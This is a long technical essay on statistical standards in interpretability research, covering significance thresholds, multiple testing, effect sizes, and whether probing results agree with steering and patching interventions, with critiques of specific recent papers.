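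The pattern remains despite all of this. The overall replication rate was 49 per cent, which implies roughly 47 findings in the stronger group and 56 in the weaker one. Each group's replication rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, far less than the 46-point gap between them. But about one in four findings with a p-value below 0.005 still did not replicate. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) reanalysed the same data and found that the 0.005 rule predicted replication nearly as well as markets in which researchers bet on the outcomes, though both were often wrong.

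It is less clear how far these rates apply to interpretability. In psychology, a p-value just under 0.05 may be the result of p-hacking, trying several analyses and reporting one that worked. Bogdan thinks interpretability researchers have little incentive to do this, in which case their weaker results might replicate more than 28 per cent of the time. But a researcher who reports the best of many layers is also choosing among analyses, which makes the p-value inaccurate whatever the motive. The psychology rates are a good reason for caution in interpretability, but should not be used to estimate how often its results replicate.

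### A new default, a justified threshold or no line

Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017), in *Redefine statistical significance*, proposed 0.005 as the default for claims of new discoveries. They would call results between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". Their argument starts from how often researchers test ideas that turn out to be true. If φ is the share of tested effects that do not exist and α is the threshold, then

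share of significant results that are false = αφ / (αφ + power × (1 − φ))

"Redefine Statistical Significance" suggests that in psychology only one tested effect may be real for every ten that are not. With 80 per cent power, 38 per cent of results significant at 0.05 would then be false, compared with 6 per cent at 0.005. If only about one tested effect in a hundred is real, as might happen in a search through a network's components, 38 per cent of results significant at 0.005 would be false, and 11 per cent at 0.001.

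Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, replied that researchers should report and justify all their design choices, including the threshold. According to *Redefine or Justify?*, a later comment on the dispute, Lakens and colleagues want researchers to set the threshold before collecting data and to stop using the term "statistically significant". The timing is essential because someone who has already seen p = 0.03 can easily think of a reason why 0.05 was appropriate.

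Others would drop the significance threshold and treat the p-value as a continuous measure, alongside effect sizes and confidence intervals. This avoids treating 0.049 and 0.051 as different kinds of result. Many of Benjamin's co-authors also prefer other methods to significance tests, but the group saw no consensus on a replacement.

The positions are closer than the titles suggest. Benjamin and colleagues agree that the right threshold depends on the prior odds, the number of tests and the relative seriousness of each kind of error. Later evidence also counts against using a single threshold for every field. Replication Index estimates that a threshold of 0.01 keeps false discoveries below 5 per cent in some literatures, but that in others even 0.001 does not.

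Lakens and colleagues have the better general rule for interpretability, because the size of the search varies so much between studies. Bogdan's 0.001 is a sensible default for a single planned test. Reporting the exact p-value and the number of tests behind it also lets readers apply their own, stricter standard.

### Five in a hundred million

Genetics has a threshold that follows from the size of the search. A genome-wide association study looks for places in the genome where people with a disease tend to differ from people without it. It may examine many millions of common variants, but people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the tests overlap. Geneticists treat the whole search as about a million independent tests and apply the Bonferroni correction:

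0.05 / 1,000,000 = 0.00000005, or 5 × 10⁻⁸

At p < 0.001, the same search would produce about a thousand false positives.

Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests gives very different thresholds across interpretability studies. The threshold is about 0.00035 for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, and one in a million for an autoencoder with 50,000 features tested one by one against a single label. Testing every pair of those features against each other takes about 1.25 billion tests and lowers the threshold to 4 × 10⁻¹¹. A p-value of 0.001 is good evidence for a feature the researcher named in advance, but it is nearly worthless for one picked out of 50,000, because about 50 features would reach it by chance.

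Geneticists could adopt a single p-value threshold because every study of common human variants searches much the same genome, but interpretability researchers can't, since each new model or autoencoder changes the number of candidates. That number also has to include the layers, prompts and methods that a researcher tried but didn't report.

### Testing while the data accumulate

Collecting more data and testing again after a disappointing p-value raises the false positive rate. If a researcher runs a test after every new prompt and stops as soon as p < 0.05, each test is another chance for noise to produce a significant result. The tests share most of their data, so the rate rises more slowly than it would with independent tests. With no real effect, the false positive rate is about 14 per cent with five evenly spaced tests, 19 per cent with ten, and 37 per cent with a hundred.

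Bogdan is right to recommend a stricter threshold, but the figures given for it are too optimistic. Bogdan puts the error from a hundred tests at 12 per cent, which is closer to the correct figure for four. A threshold of 0.01 keeps the overall error near 5 per cent for about ten tests, but a hundred tests require a threshold of about 0.004.

A threshold of 0.001 also limits the false positives that come from testing repeatedly as data are collected. A researcher who tests after each of 100 prompts and stops early only if p < 0.001 will get a false positive less than 2 per cent of the time. If the researcher tests once, collects one more batch and tests again, the rate is at most 0.2 per cent, twice the threshold. The researcher should still set a maximum sample size in advance, because with unlimited data and tests, noise will eventually pass any fixed threshold.

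### A tiny p-value for a tiny effect

Cheap data also make it easy to detect effects that hardly matter. Suppose a feature's activity has a correlation of r = 0.02 with refusal. For n independent prompts, the test statistic is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

With 1,000 prompts, t is 0.63 and p is about 0.53. With 100,000 prompts, t is 6.3 and p is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which would pass even the geneticists' threshold. The correlation is 0.02 in both cases and accounts for only 0.04 per cent of the variation in refusal (r² = 0.0004). If the feature were active on half the prompts and the model refused half of them, someone guessing refusals from the feature would be right 51 per cent of the time.

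The confidence interval is more informative than the p-value here. With 1,000 prompts, it runs from −0.04 to 0.08, so the feature might be weakly related to refusal or not related at all. With 100,000, it runs from 0.014 to 0.026, so there is almost certainly a correlation, but a very small one.

Some small effects matter. A change that raises the rate of harmful answers by 0.1 percentage points adds a thousand harmful answers per million requests. Ablating a component may also have a small effect because backup pathways compensate for it. Researchers should therefore decide before the experiment how large an effect their claim requires. Claiming that a feature is involved in refusal requires a much smaller effect than claiming that it controls refusal.

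Small samples inflate the effect sizes that reach significance, because only an overestimate is likely to pass the threshold. *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices* cites an analysis of nearly 8,000 psychology papers that estimated their median power at about 36 per cent. At that power, estimates that pass p < 0.05 are on average about 1.6 times the true effect. Lowering the threshold to 0.001 without enlarging the sample gives fewer false findings, but the few estimates that pass are on average about 2.3 times the true effect.

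Effects shrink in this way when studies are replicated. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate claims from 164 papers. About half of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the originals to 0.10 in the replications. Tyner and colleagues also note that an original study and its replication can share a confound, so a result may replicate reliably and still be misinterpreted. No p-value protects against this, since a probe that benefits from leakage, for example, can pass any threshold.

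### How averaging changes an effect size

A researcher can make an effect look much larger by averaging, without any change to the network. Suppose a feature's activity at a single token has a correlation r with some property of the whole answer, such as whether it is correct. If the researcher first averages the feature over the n tokens of each answer, the correlation becomes

r × √( n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) )

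where ρ is the correlation between the feature's activity at two tokens of the same answer. With r = 0.10, n = 100 and ρ = 0.04, averaging raises the correlation to 0.45. The token-to-token noise mostly cancels, while whatever distinguishes one answer from another remains.

Both numbers are correct, but 0.10 applies to a monitor that must decide at each token whether to stop the model, and 0.45 applies to a tool that reviews finished answers. Bogdan points out that a probe that is moderately accurate on one token may be more impressive than a more accurate one that sees the whole response.

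Averaging over prompts has a similar effect on standardised measures such as Cohen's d, which for a patching experiment is the average effect divided by its standard deviation. Suppose a patch raises the refusal logit gap by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. Then d is 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small. If the researcher averages the prompts in batches of 25 and treats each batch as one observation, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 and d rises to 1.0, which they call large. The shift in the logit gap is still 0.2, so reporting the effect in its original units is safer.

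An average can also hide a large effect completely. *Interpretability As A Science*, an essay on applying hypothesis tests to networks, gives an example with two inputs whose scores are 0.4 and −0.2 before a change to the model, and −2.9 and 3.1 afterwards. Each score has moved by 3.3, but the total is 0.2 both times, so the average is unchanged. Squaring the differences before adding them reveals the change. But it also counts every disturbance as an effect, even a random one, so a researcher should no longer expect an irrelevant intervention to have an effect of zero.

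### Large compared with what?

Suppose a patch raises the logit gap between refusing and complying by 0.3 on average. This number is hard to interpret without something to compare it to. The table lists three reference points, with invented values that would make the same shift look large or small.

| Reference point | 0.3 looks large | 0.3 looks small |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift from an equally large change in a random direction | 0.01 | 0.25 |
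| Total effect of switching the whole input | 0.5 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the effect across prompts | 0.1 | 3 |

The random direction shows how much of the shift any disturbance to the layer would produce. The study of clarifying questions also used this comparison. Dividing the shift by the total effect gives the fraction of the behaviour that runs through the component, which is 60 per cent in the left-hand column and 3 per cent in the right. This fraction is unstable if the two inputs produce nearly the same output, because the divisor is then close to zero. The spread shows whether 0.3 describes a typical prompt. With a standard deviation of 3, the patch probably pushes almost half the prompts in the opposite direction.

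The effect of a shift also depends on the starting gap between the logits. Suppose "I", which begins a refusal, and "Sure" are the only plausible first tokens. If the logit of "I" minus that of "Sure" is −4, a shift of 0.3 raises the chance of refusal from 1.8 to 2.4 per cent. If the gap is zero, the same shift raises it from 50 to 57 per cent. A component can therefore seem unimportant on clear-cut requests but change the outcome of many borderline ones.

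Researchers often scale the result of replacing part of a model against a baseline. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts, and *loss recovered* compares three values of it:

(loss after the replacement − baseline loss) / (original loss − baseline loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and rises to 3.3 after the replacement. With a baseline loss of 5.0, the replacement recovers 85 per cent. With a more destructive baseline that has a loss of 10.0, it recovers 96 per cent. The score rises because the baseline is worse, even though the explanation is no better. *Interpretability As A Science* recommends comparing the result with a distribution of alternatives, such as other functions in the same place or other parts of the model. The right alternatives depend on the claim, just as apples may contain a lot of vitamin C compared with other foods but not compared with other fruits.

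Some claims predict no effect. If a component computes a certain function, a researcher should be able to substitute that function without changing the output. A non-significant difference is poor evidence for this, because a small sample can produce one even when the substitution changes the output. The researcher should instead choose the largest difference that would be negligible, say a loss of 0.05, and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. More data narrows the interval, which makes this easier to show when the claim is true.

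### Can a pattern be convincing without a statistic?

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic argue that researchers may measure a metric very carefully without establishing that the metric tracks the property of interest. In their own team's work on a training method for finding features, the summary statistics looked promising, and the researchers realised that the statistics were misleading only when they inspected the features.

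One proposal is to look for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or an artefact of the measurement. The guiding example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope, which needed no error bars. A modern example is the pattern of weights between the curve-detecting neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The argument is that such patterns are convincing even if researchers picked them out from many dull ones.

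Evidence from autoencoders supports the complaint about metrics. The interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues tested did not reliably distinguish trained transformers from random ones, but inspecting the features revealed a difference. A smaller p-value for the difference in scores would not have helped.

The positive proposal is harder to accept in full. Detail can rule out noise without revealing where the structure came from. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge this for saliency maps, which may look highly structured because the original image was. The weights between curve detectors are a stronger case because they are part of the network, so no input image can supply the pattern. Experienced observers can also be wrong about what is too intricate to be an artefact. Around 1900, some astronomers drew elaborate maps of nonexistent canals on Mars.

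Researchers can test such an impression without reducing the pattern to a metric by using what statisticians call a line-up. They hide the real picture among 19 others made in exactly the same way from randomised networks, then ask someone who has seen none of them to pick the one that stands out. If the real picture is no different from the rest, that person has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it. If three people each see the real picture among a fresh set of 19 and all pick it, the p-value is 1/8,000, well below Bogdan's 0.001. Saliency maps that look the same after randomisation would fail this test, however intricate they are, while the curve-detector weights would very probably pass.

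A line-up can establish that a structure exists. Olah and Jermyn claim this for the curve detectors, and they accept that people could still argue over how to interpret them. Hooke could ignore hundreds of dull specimens and still have discovered cells, but a researcher who wants to claim that most of a network is organised like its best-looking example also has to count the less striking examples.

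## Is readable information used, and at the same layers?

A probing result can pass every test described so far even if the network ignores the information the probe finds, as it does the sum i + j in the toy adding network. Several studies have looked for such unused information in trained networks. Some also tested the assumption that the layer where a probe reads a property best is the layer where changing that property has the most effect. If that were true, researchers could find this layer from a plot of probe accuracy instead of searching for it with interventions, which takes more compute.

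### Training a network that has no use for tense

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data where the property they later probed for could not help with the task. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One training set contained 69,652 pairs, all with both sentences in the past tense, so a network gained nothing by distinguishing past from present. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large random sample of ordinary pairs, where tense varied and might have helped. They did the same for whether the subject was singular or plural, and for whether the object was singular or plural.

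These are the probe accuracies, in per cent, for one of their four network designs. Guessing would give 50.

| Property | Trained on ordinary pairs | Trained on pairs where the property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

In the other designs, too, the two networks differed by at most 3 points. Memorising words cannot explain the probe's scores, because the verbs and nouns that carried the property in its test sentences did not appear in its training sentences.

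Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense in the same design fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent.

The control was imperfect because the software that sorted sentences by tense agreed with an existing set of labels only 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably ended up in the past-tense set. The networks were also small and predate the use of transformers in this kind of work. The study did not intervene on them, so we can't tell from it whether the ordinary networks used tense. It does show that the probe would score about the same whether or not they did, so the score is very poor evidence of use.

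### Erasing what a probe can read

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) tested whether BERT uses the information that probes can read from it. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, then removed the direction it relied on from the activations. They repeated this with new probes until linear probes could no longer find the property, then measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions to estimate how much damage the procedure itself causes.

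How well a probe could read a property did not predict how much erasing that property harmed BERT's predictions. For instance, probes could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but erasing that information hardly affected the predictions, while erasing part-of-speech information harmed them a lot. Each extra round of removal may also remove unrelated information, so later researchers call for erasure that is both complete and selective.

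In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively and gave it factual statements to judge "True" or "False". At layer 20, a probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction flipped 18 per cent of the model's answers.

To find out which parts of the direction were responsible, they used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction matched the probe's, and by how much a small change in the feature shifted the gap between the "True" and "False" logits. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

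They then removed different sets of 16 features and recorded how many answers flipped and how far the probe's score moved relative to its usual size.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting how active each feature is | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
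| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features that best matched the probe moved its score three times as far as the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Anyone who inspects a probe's weights to learn what the model uses could therefore pick the wrong features.

The title overstates the results. Even the closest matches flipped about eight times as many answers as random features did. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for how active each feature was, the most effective set came from the probe. In the abstract, the shared features flipped 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for features that only the probe favoured. On statements not used for the rankings, the figures were 12 and 8.5 per cent. All these results come from one layer of one model on one task.

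### Where should one edit a fact?

Two kinds of intervention can also give mismatched results. In causal tracing, a researcher gives a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", adds noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers correctly, and then restores the original activations at one layer. If the answer returns, that layer carries enough information to produce it. Earlier work had found that the effect of restoring activations peaked in the middle layers and used this to justify editing weights there, for example to make a model place the Space Needle in another city.

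In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the peaks indicated where to edit. They traced facts in GPT-J, an open language model, and edited the same facts at different layers. The tracing results did not help in choosing the layer for overwriting one fact with another. In one variant of the editing task, the tracing results were related to success, but the edited layer alone predicted it far better.

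Tracing results can be correct even when edits succeed at other layers. Tracing finds layers where restoring the old activations is enough to recover an answer, while editing requires a layer where new weights can override that answer. Suppose layer 10 normally supplies the city and layer 14 passes it on. An edit at layer 16 could still succeed by adding a stronger signal for a different city, even though layer 16 had no part in storing the fact. So the layer with the largest causal effect is evidence about the particular change that was tested, and choosing a layer for another kind of change requires testing that change.

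### The layer that reads best and the layer that steers best

The most direct comparison of probing and steering comes from Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, who studied emotion in three models that accept text, sound and images. In their main model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they trained probes to recognise five emotions from sounds or images and tested them on text. Accuracy peaked at about 56 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing, in the last of the model's 28 layers (layer 27, counting from 0). It might have peaked at a different layer if the probes had been trained and tested on text alone.

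For steering, they took the difference between the average activations for joyful and neutral samples, and removed from it the two directions along which all the samples varied most. They added the resulting vector, scaled to 12 per cent of the length of the activations it was added to, while the model responded to 30 neutral prompts. A separate classifier scored the responses for joy from 0 to 1.

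| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95% interval | Change with a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to +0.128 | +0.019 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to +0.313 | −0.067 |
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 together | +0.549 | +0.393 to +0.693 | −0.098 |

The paper's headline result is that steering in the middle layers is about 26 times as strong as steering at layer 27, the best probing layer (0.549 versus 0.021). However, the first figure comes from four injections and the second from only one, and the second is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The ratio would be about 4 if the true effect at layer 27 were at the top of its interval, and undefined if that effect were zero.

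Layer 18 is the fairer comparison because it also received a single injection. Its effect was 0.13 larger than layer 27's, but its interval also includes zero, though barely. Treating the two estimates as independent gives the difference a margin of error of about 0.19. A paired analysis might be more precise, since both conditions used the same prompts, but the paper does not report one.

Wang and colleagues argue that the position of the injection matters more than the number of layers, because moving it from layer 27 to layer 18 multiplies the effect by seven. This ratio, too, is large because the effect it starts from is close to zero. In absolute terms, the move adds 0.13, while steering three more layers adds another 0.40.

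A larger experiment in the same paper gives better evidence. It steered each layer separately for three emotions, with 20 prompts and five random seeds per setting. The effects were near zero in the first six layers and the last three. At the strength used above, joy peaked at layer 18 (+0.194), anger at layer 17 (+0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (+0.040). These peak effects are probably overestimates, since each is the largest of 28 layers. Sadness also had another peak at layer 5 when the steering was weaker, but three peaks placed at random would fall as close together as these three only about 4 per cent of the time. It is fairly safe to say that joy, at least, is easier to steer from the middle of this model than from its last layer.

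#### How far apart do the peaks have to be?

Wang and colleagues preregistered two criteria and would accept either as showing that probe accuracy and steering effect vary differently across layers. The first was a correlation below 0.30 between the two measures, and the second was a distance of at least five layers between their peaks.

| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Distance | Correlation |
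|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 7 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 9 | 0.36 |

All three models met the distance criterion, but none met the correlation criterion. The team made distance its main criterion after the correlation had missed its threshold in the first model. The distance criterion is also easy to meet by chance, because two peaks at random layers would be at least five layers apart 70 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model. All three models would meet it about 40 per cent of the time.

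The correlations deserve more attention than the paper gives them. They are all positive, so layers that were better for probing also tended to be better for steering. Probe accuracy seems to be a rough guide to where steering works, although the layer where it peaked was a bad choice for steering in Qwen.

In MiniCPM the order is reversed, and probing peaks nine layers before steering does, so steering slightly earlier than the best probing layer is not a general rule either. Steering MiniCPM towards joy at four layers at once had no detectable effect (+0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to +0.122), so its steering peak may be the top of a nearly flat curve. Only two models therefore solidly support the paper's claim that the best steering depth is an "architectural invariant".

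A probe at the last layer can use everything the network has computed, but steering there should fail because the added vector has no later layers to act through and can only change the logits directly. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by converting the activations at each layer of Qwen into logits. Words for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates only at layer 23, after the best layers for steering.

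They also proposed a formula in which steering works best at layers where a property is already readable and enough layers remain. It predicted peaks at layers 20, 16 and 10, and the actual peaks were at 20, 15 and 19. They fitted two thresholds per model to predict one number, so the two successes are weak evidence, and the miss by nine layers is a serious problem.

### An answer that the probe finds and the model misses

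Information can also be readable but unused when a model makes a mistake. In "John promised Mary to leave", John will leave, but in "John told Mary to leave", it is Mary. A model that always picks the nearer name will get the "told" sentence right and the "promised" sentence wrong.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested this with 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, split evenly between the two types. Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a very small chat model, answered only 25 per cent of the questions about "promised"-type sentences correctly, but the best probe on its activations identified the right person 90 per cent of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the answer but fails to use it.

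They then tried two interventions on this model. In the first, they pushed the activations along the probe's direction, towards the correct answer. This corrected none of the 18 wrong answers at any strength. In the second, they copied the activations at the two names and the verb from another sentence of the same type. At layer 26, copying from a sentence the model had answered correctly fixed wrong answers 37 percentage points more often than copying from one it had answered incorrectly. At layer 20, it fixed them 5 points less often.

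The probe had peaked at layer 16. In two models without instruction tuning (the further training that turns a model into an assistant), patching worked best within about two layers of the probing peak. In the two instruction-tuned models it worked best ten layers later. Lu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves the point at which the output can use the information.

That is an interesting hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin:

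- The patching experiments started at each model's probing peak and moved towards the output, so they could not have found a stronger effect at an earlier layer.
- Layer 16 was the best layer for a probe scored on both types of sentence. For "promised"-type sentences alone, which supplied the patching result, the best layer was 19, and the distance shrinks to seven.
- The patching effects swing widely. For "told"-type sentences in the same model, they went from −35 points at layers 22 to 24 to +35 at layer 26. With only 24 sentences of each type and no intervals on these effects, much of this could be noise.

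The claim that the small model encodes the answer is doubtful too. When Lu and colleagues tested the probe on verbs that had not appeared in its training data, its accuracy on "promised"-type sentences dropped sharply. The probe had apparently learned which verbs go with which answer. This would also explain why steering had no effect, since the direction may have represented the verb rather than the person leaving.

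Only the largest model, Qwen3-14B Instruct, had a probe that worked on new verbs, with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 96 per cent on familiar ones, so this model does seem to encode who leaves. In one test format it chose the right paraphrase for only 58 per cent of "promised"-type sentences, but it got 94 to 96 per cent right in versions that averaged over both orders of the two options. The model with the best evidence of encoding therefore mostly uses the information, at least when the effect of option order is averaged out.

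Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, similarly conclude that missing information cannot explain why Emu3, a model trained on text and images, fails at a set of navigation puzzles. Emu3 answered only 12 to 18 per cent of them correctly, although a probe could predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether the route ended ahead of the starting point or behind it. However, the probe worked best at the embedding layer, so it may well have picked up on the wording of the directions rather than an endpoint that the model had worked out. Before claiming that a model knows an answer but does not use it, researchers should rule out that the probe is working out the answer itself.

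### Why can an intervention fail on information that the network uses?

Failed steering is tempting evidence that a network ignores a property. A network with two activations shows why this can be wrong, even when the probe is perfect. Suppose that

a₁ = s + 5n and a₂ = n

where s is the property of interest, either +1 or −1, and n is unrelated noise. A linear probe can recover s exactly by computing a₁ − 5a₂. Its direction, (1, −5), points mostly along a₂, which contains no information about s but is useful for cancelling the noise.

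Now suppose that later layers read only a₁. They use s, although they get a noisy version of it. If a researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations, a₁ becomes

(25/26)s + 5n

so 96 per cent of the signal is still there, and the output hardly changes. Steering does little better. A push of length 1 along the probe's direction changes a₁ by only 1/√26, or about 0.2. The difference between the average activations for s = +1 and s = −1 points along (1, 0), because the noise averages out. A push of the same length in that direction changes a₁ by 1, which is five times as much.

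If the later layers instead computed a₁ − 5a₂ themselves, the probe's direction would be the better one by the same factor. Which direction works depends on what the later layers read, and nothing in the training of a probe takes that into account. (The example also shows why amnesic probing needs several rounds. After the first removal, s is still partly readable from what remains.)

Probes with similar accuracy can rely on different features. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic probes for truth with different penalties on large weights, and every probe classified at least 98 per cent of its training statements correctly. They compared the 30 most important features under the strongest penalty with the 30 most important under no penalty. Only 7 per cent of the features that appeared in either list appeared in both.

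In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate the emotions in a story after each sentence. A probe at layer 9 predicted the model's ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, but steering along the probe's weights at a single layer did not change the ratings. Probes at later layers showed the effect fading within a few layers. Steering across a span of seven layers made the effect last to the output. Steering with the difference between average activations changed the ratings even at a single layer.

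A researcher who had tried only the first method would have concluded that the model does not use this information. Bigelow and colleagues think that later layers corrected the change, but the curve would fade in the same way if the added vector had stayed in the residual stream without registering on later probes. This could happen because each layer's probe has its own weights.

Removing a direction from a model's activations can reveal an effect that adding it does not. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts text and images, Zhang and colleagues computed the difference between the average activations for text and for images. Removing this direction at layer 8 lowered accuracy on text puzzles about coloured objects by 76 percentage points, one of the largest effects in the paper, while accuracy on logic puzzles rose by 2 points. Adding the direction at the same layer, or strengthening what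 was already there, changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 points. They suggest that more of the signal does not help because the model already makes nearly full use of it.

An experiment can miss a real effect in other ways. A backup component may do the same job, as when A and B both signal danger. The intervention may be too weak to change the model's answer, or so strong that the model stops working properly. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the strongest interventions pushed the model towards whichever option it favoured under heavy disturbance. The sample may also be too small. Even if steering corrected 15 per cent of wrong answers on average, 18 attempts would produce no corrections about 5 per cent of the time.

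A failed intervention is therefore evidence about one direction, at one place and strength, with one measure of success. It becomes much more informative if the same procedure succeeds on a property that the model is known to use, because that rules out the possibility that the procedure never works. (A successful intervention can mislead too, for different reasons.)

### When probing and intervention agree

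Truth is one of the better examples of agreement between probes and interventions. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found directions in language models' activations that separated true from false simple factual statements, including on topics that had not been used to find the directions. Intervening along these directions could make a model treat false statements as true and true statements as false. Directions computed from the difference between the average activations for true and false statements classified new statements about as well as those from other probes, but had more effect on the model's output. We would expect this from the example with a₁ and a₂ if later layers read the activations that carry truth, noisy or not.

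A layer chosen by probing can also be a good place to intervene. Bonás and colleagues chose their layer by probe accuracy, and steering there made harmful tool calls far more common. Another layer might have worked better, but the result is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' view that choosing a layer by probing is a mistake.

Chameleon-7B, another model trained on text and images, is a weaker example than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues removed the direction that separates its text embeddings from its image embeddings, then tested the model on text-only puzzles. Removing the direction at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation puzzles by 27.6 percentage points but raised accuracy on Boolean logic by 5.6. They report that the accuracy of a probe restricted to this direction also peaks at layer 5, where it distinguishes navigation puzzles from logic puzzles without error.

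But the two kinds of puzzle use different words, and a probe with access to all the activations was perfect at all 32 layers. The restricted probe averaged 94 per cent over layers 0 to 6 and 98 per cent over layers 7 to 15, and did not clearly beat probes restricted to random directions in either range. The interventions separated the layers far more clearly. Removing the direction caused a drop of at most 6 points at any of layers 0 to 4, about 28 at layer 5, and about 21 at layers 6 and 7. The probing results are compatible with a large effect starting at layer 5, but nobody could have identified that layer from them.

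The same probing test gives the opposite result in Qwen3-VL-8B. At layer 8, the direction whose removal was so damaging distinguished navigation puzzles from logic puzzles only 54 per cent of the time, while random directions averaged 82.5 per cent. The probe tested whether the direction reveals the type of puzzle, while the ablation tested whether the model needs the direction to solve one. There is no particular reason for the two results to match, so neither their agreement in Chameleon nor their disagreement in Qwen reveals much about whether the models use readable information.

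Marks and Tegmark's comparison is more informative because the probe and the intervention both concern the truth of the statement. Their most effective directions, like Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, were also differences between averages rather than classifier weights tuned to cancel noise. The successful interventions also came early enough for later layers to respond, unlike Wang and colleagues' test at layer 27. These studies differ in many other ways, so it is hard to know how much each factor contributed. Bigelow and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the type of direction. With the same model and the same emotions, they found that single-layer steering failed along the probe's weights but worked along the difference between averages.

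## How can an intervention point to the wrong mechanism?

If an experimenter patches a network while holding everything else fixed and the output changes, the patch caused the change. This doesn't show that the network normally produces the output in the same way. A patched network may reach the expected answer through a mechanism that it never uses when unpatched, and sometimes several mechanisms would have given the same experimental result.

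### Three circuits that fit equally well

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the second problem with a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is

Y = A or B

so Y is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. Either unit would be enough, as in the earlier example where A and B both signal danger.

A common way to test a proposed circuit is to ablate everything outside it and check that the behaviour survives. If a researcher keeps A and sets B to 0, then Y = A = X, which is right for both inputs. Keeping only B works just as well, and keeping both leaves the output unchanged. Only the empty circuit fails, because it always outputs 0. The test therefore can't distinguish between {A}, {B} and {A, B}. More data would not help, because the tie isn't caused by sampling error.

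Researchers often prefer the smallest circuit that works. That rule excludes {A, B}, the only complete description of the network, and ranks {A} and {B} equally. Any other rule that treats the units alike must also rank {A} and {B} equally, because swapping the units' names leaves the network unchanged.

Setting a unit to 1 by hand does settle the matter. A circuit predicts no effect from changing a unit outside it, so the candidates now disagree:

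| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mechanism is not identifiable from the ablation test alone, and *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the circuits that fit. Adding new kinds of intervention can rule out some of the circuits that fit exactly, but cannot add any. In a large network, though, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish between the candidate circuits.

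Ablating one unit at a time would also have helped, if the researcher had read the results carefully. With X = 1, setting A to 0 leaves the output at 1, which contradicts the claim that the circuit is {A}. But someone who takes "no effect" to mean "not involved" would discard A, then B for the same reason, and conclude that nothing inside the network produces the output.

### Activations that the network never produces

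The experiment that settled the question set A to 1 while B was 0. A and B are always equal in ordinary runs, so this put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. Any experiment that separates two things that normally go together has to create such a state. Doing so is safe in the toy network because we know the rule for every combination. In a trained network, we don't know how later layers will respond to a combination that never came up in training.

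Ordinary patching can also produce activations outside the natural region. Suppose all the natural activations for some kind of input lie within a distance of 1 from their average, and two of them are at (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) relative to that average. Copying the first coordinate of the first activation into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the average and so outside the region. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the natural region might have, patching single coordinates will eventually produce such points, given enough pairs.

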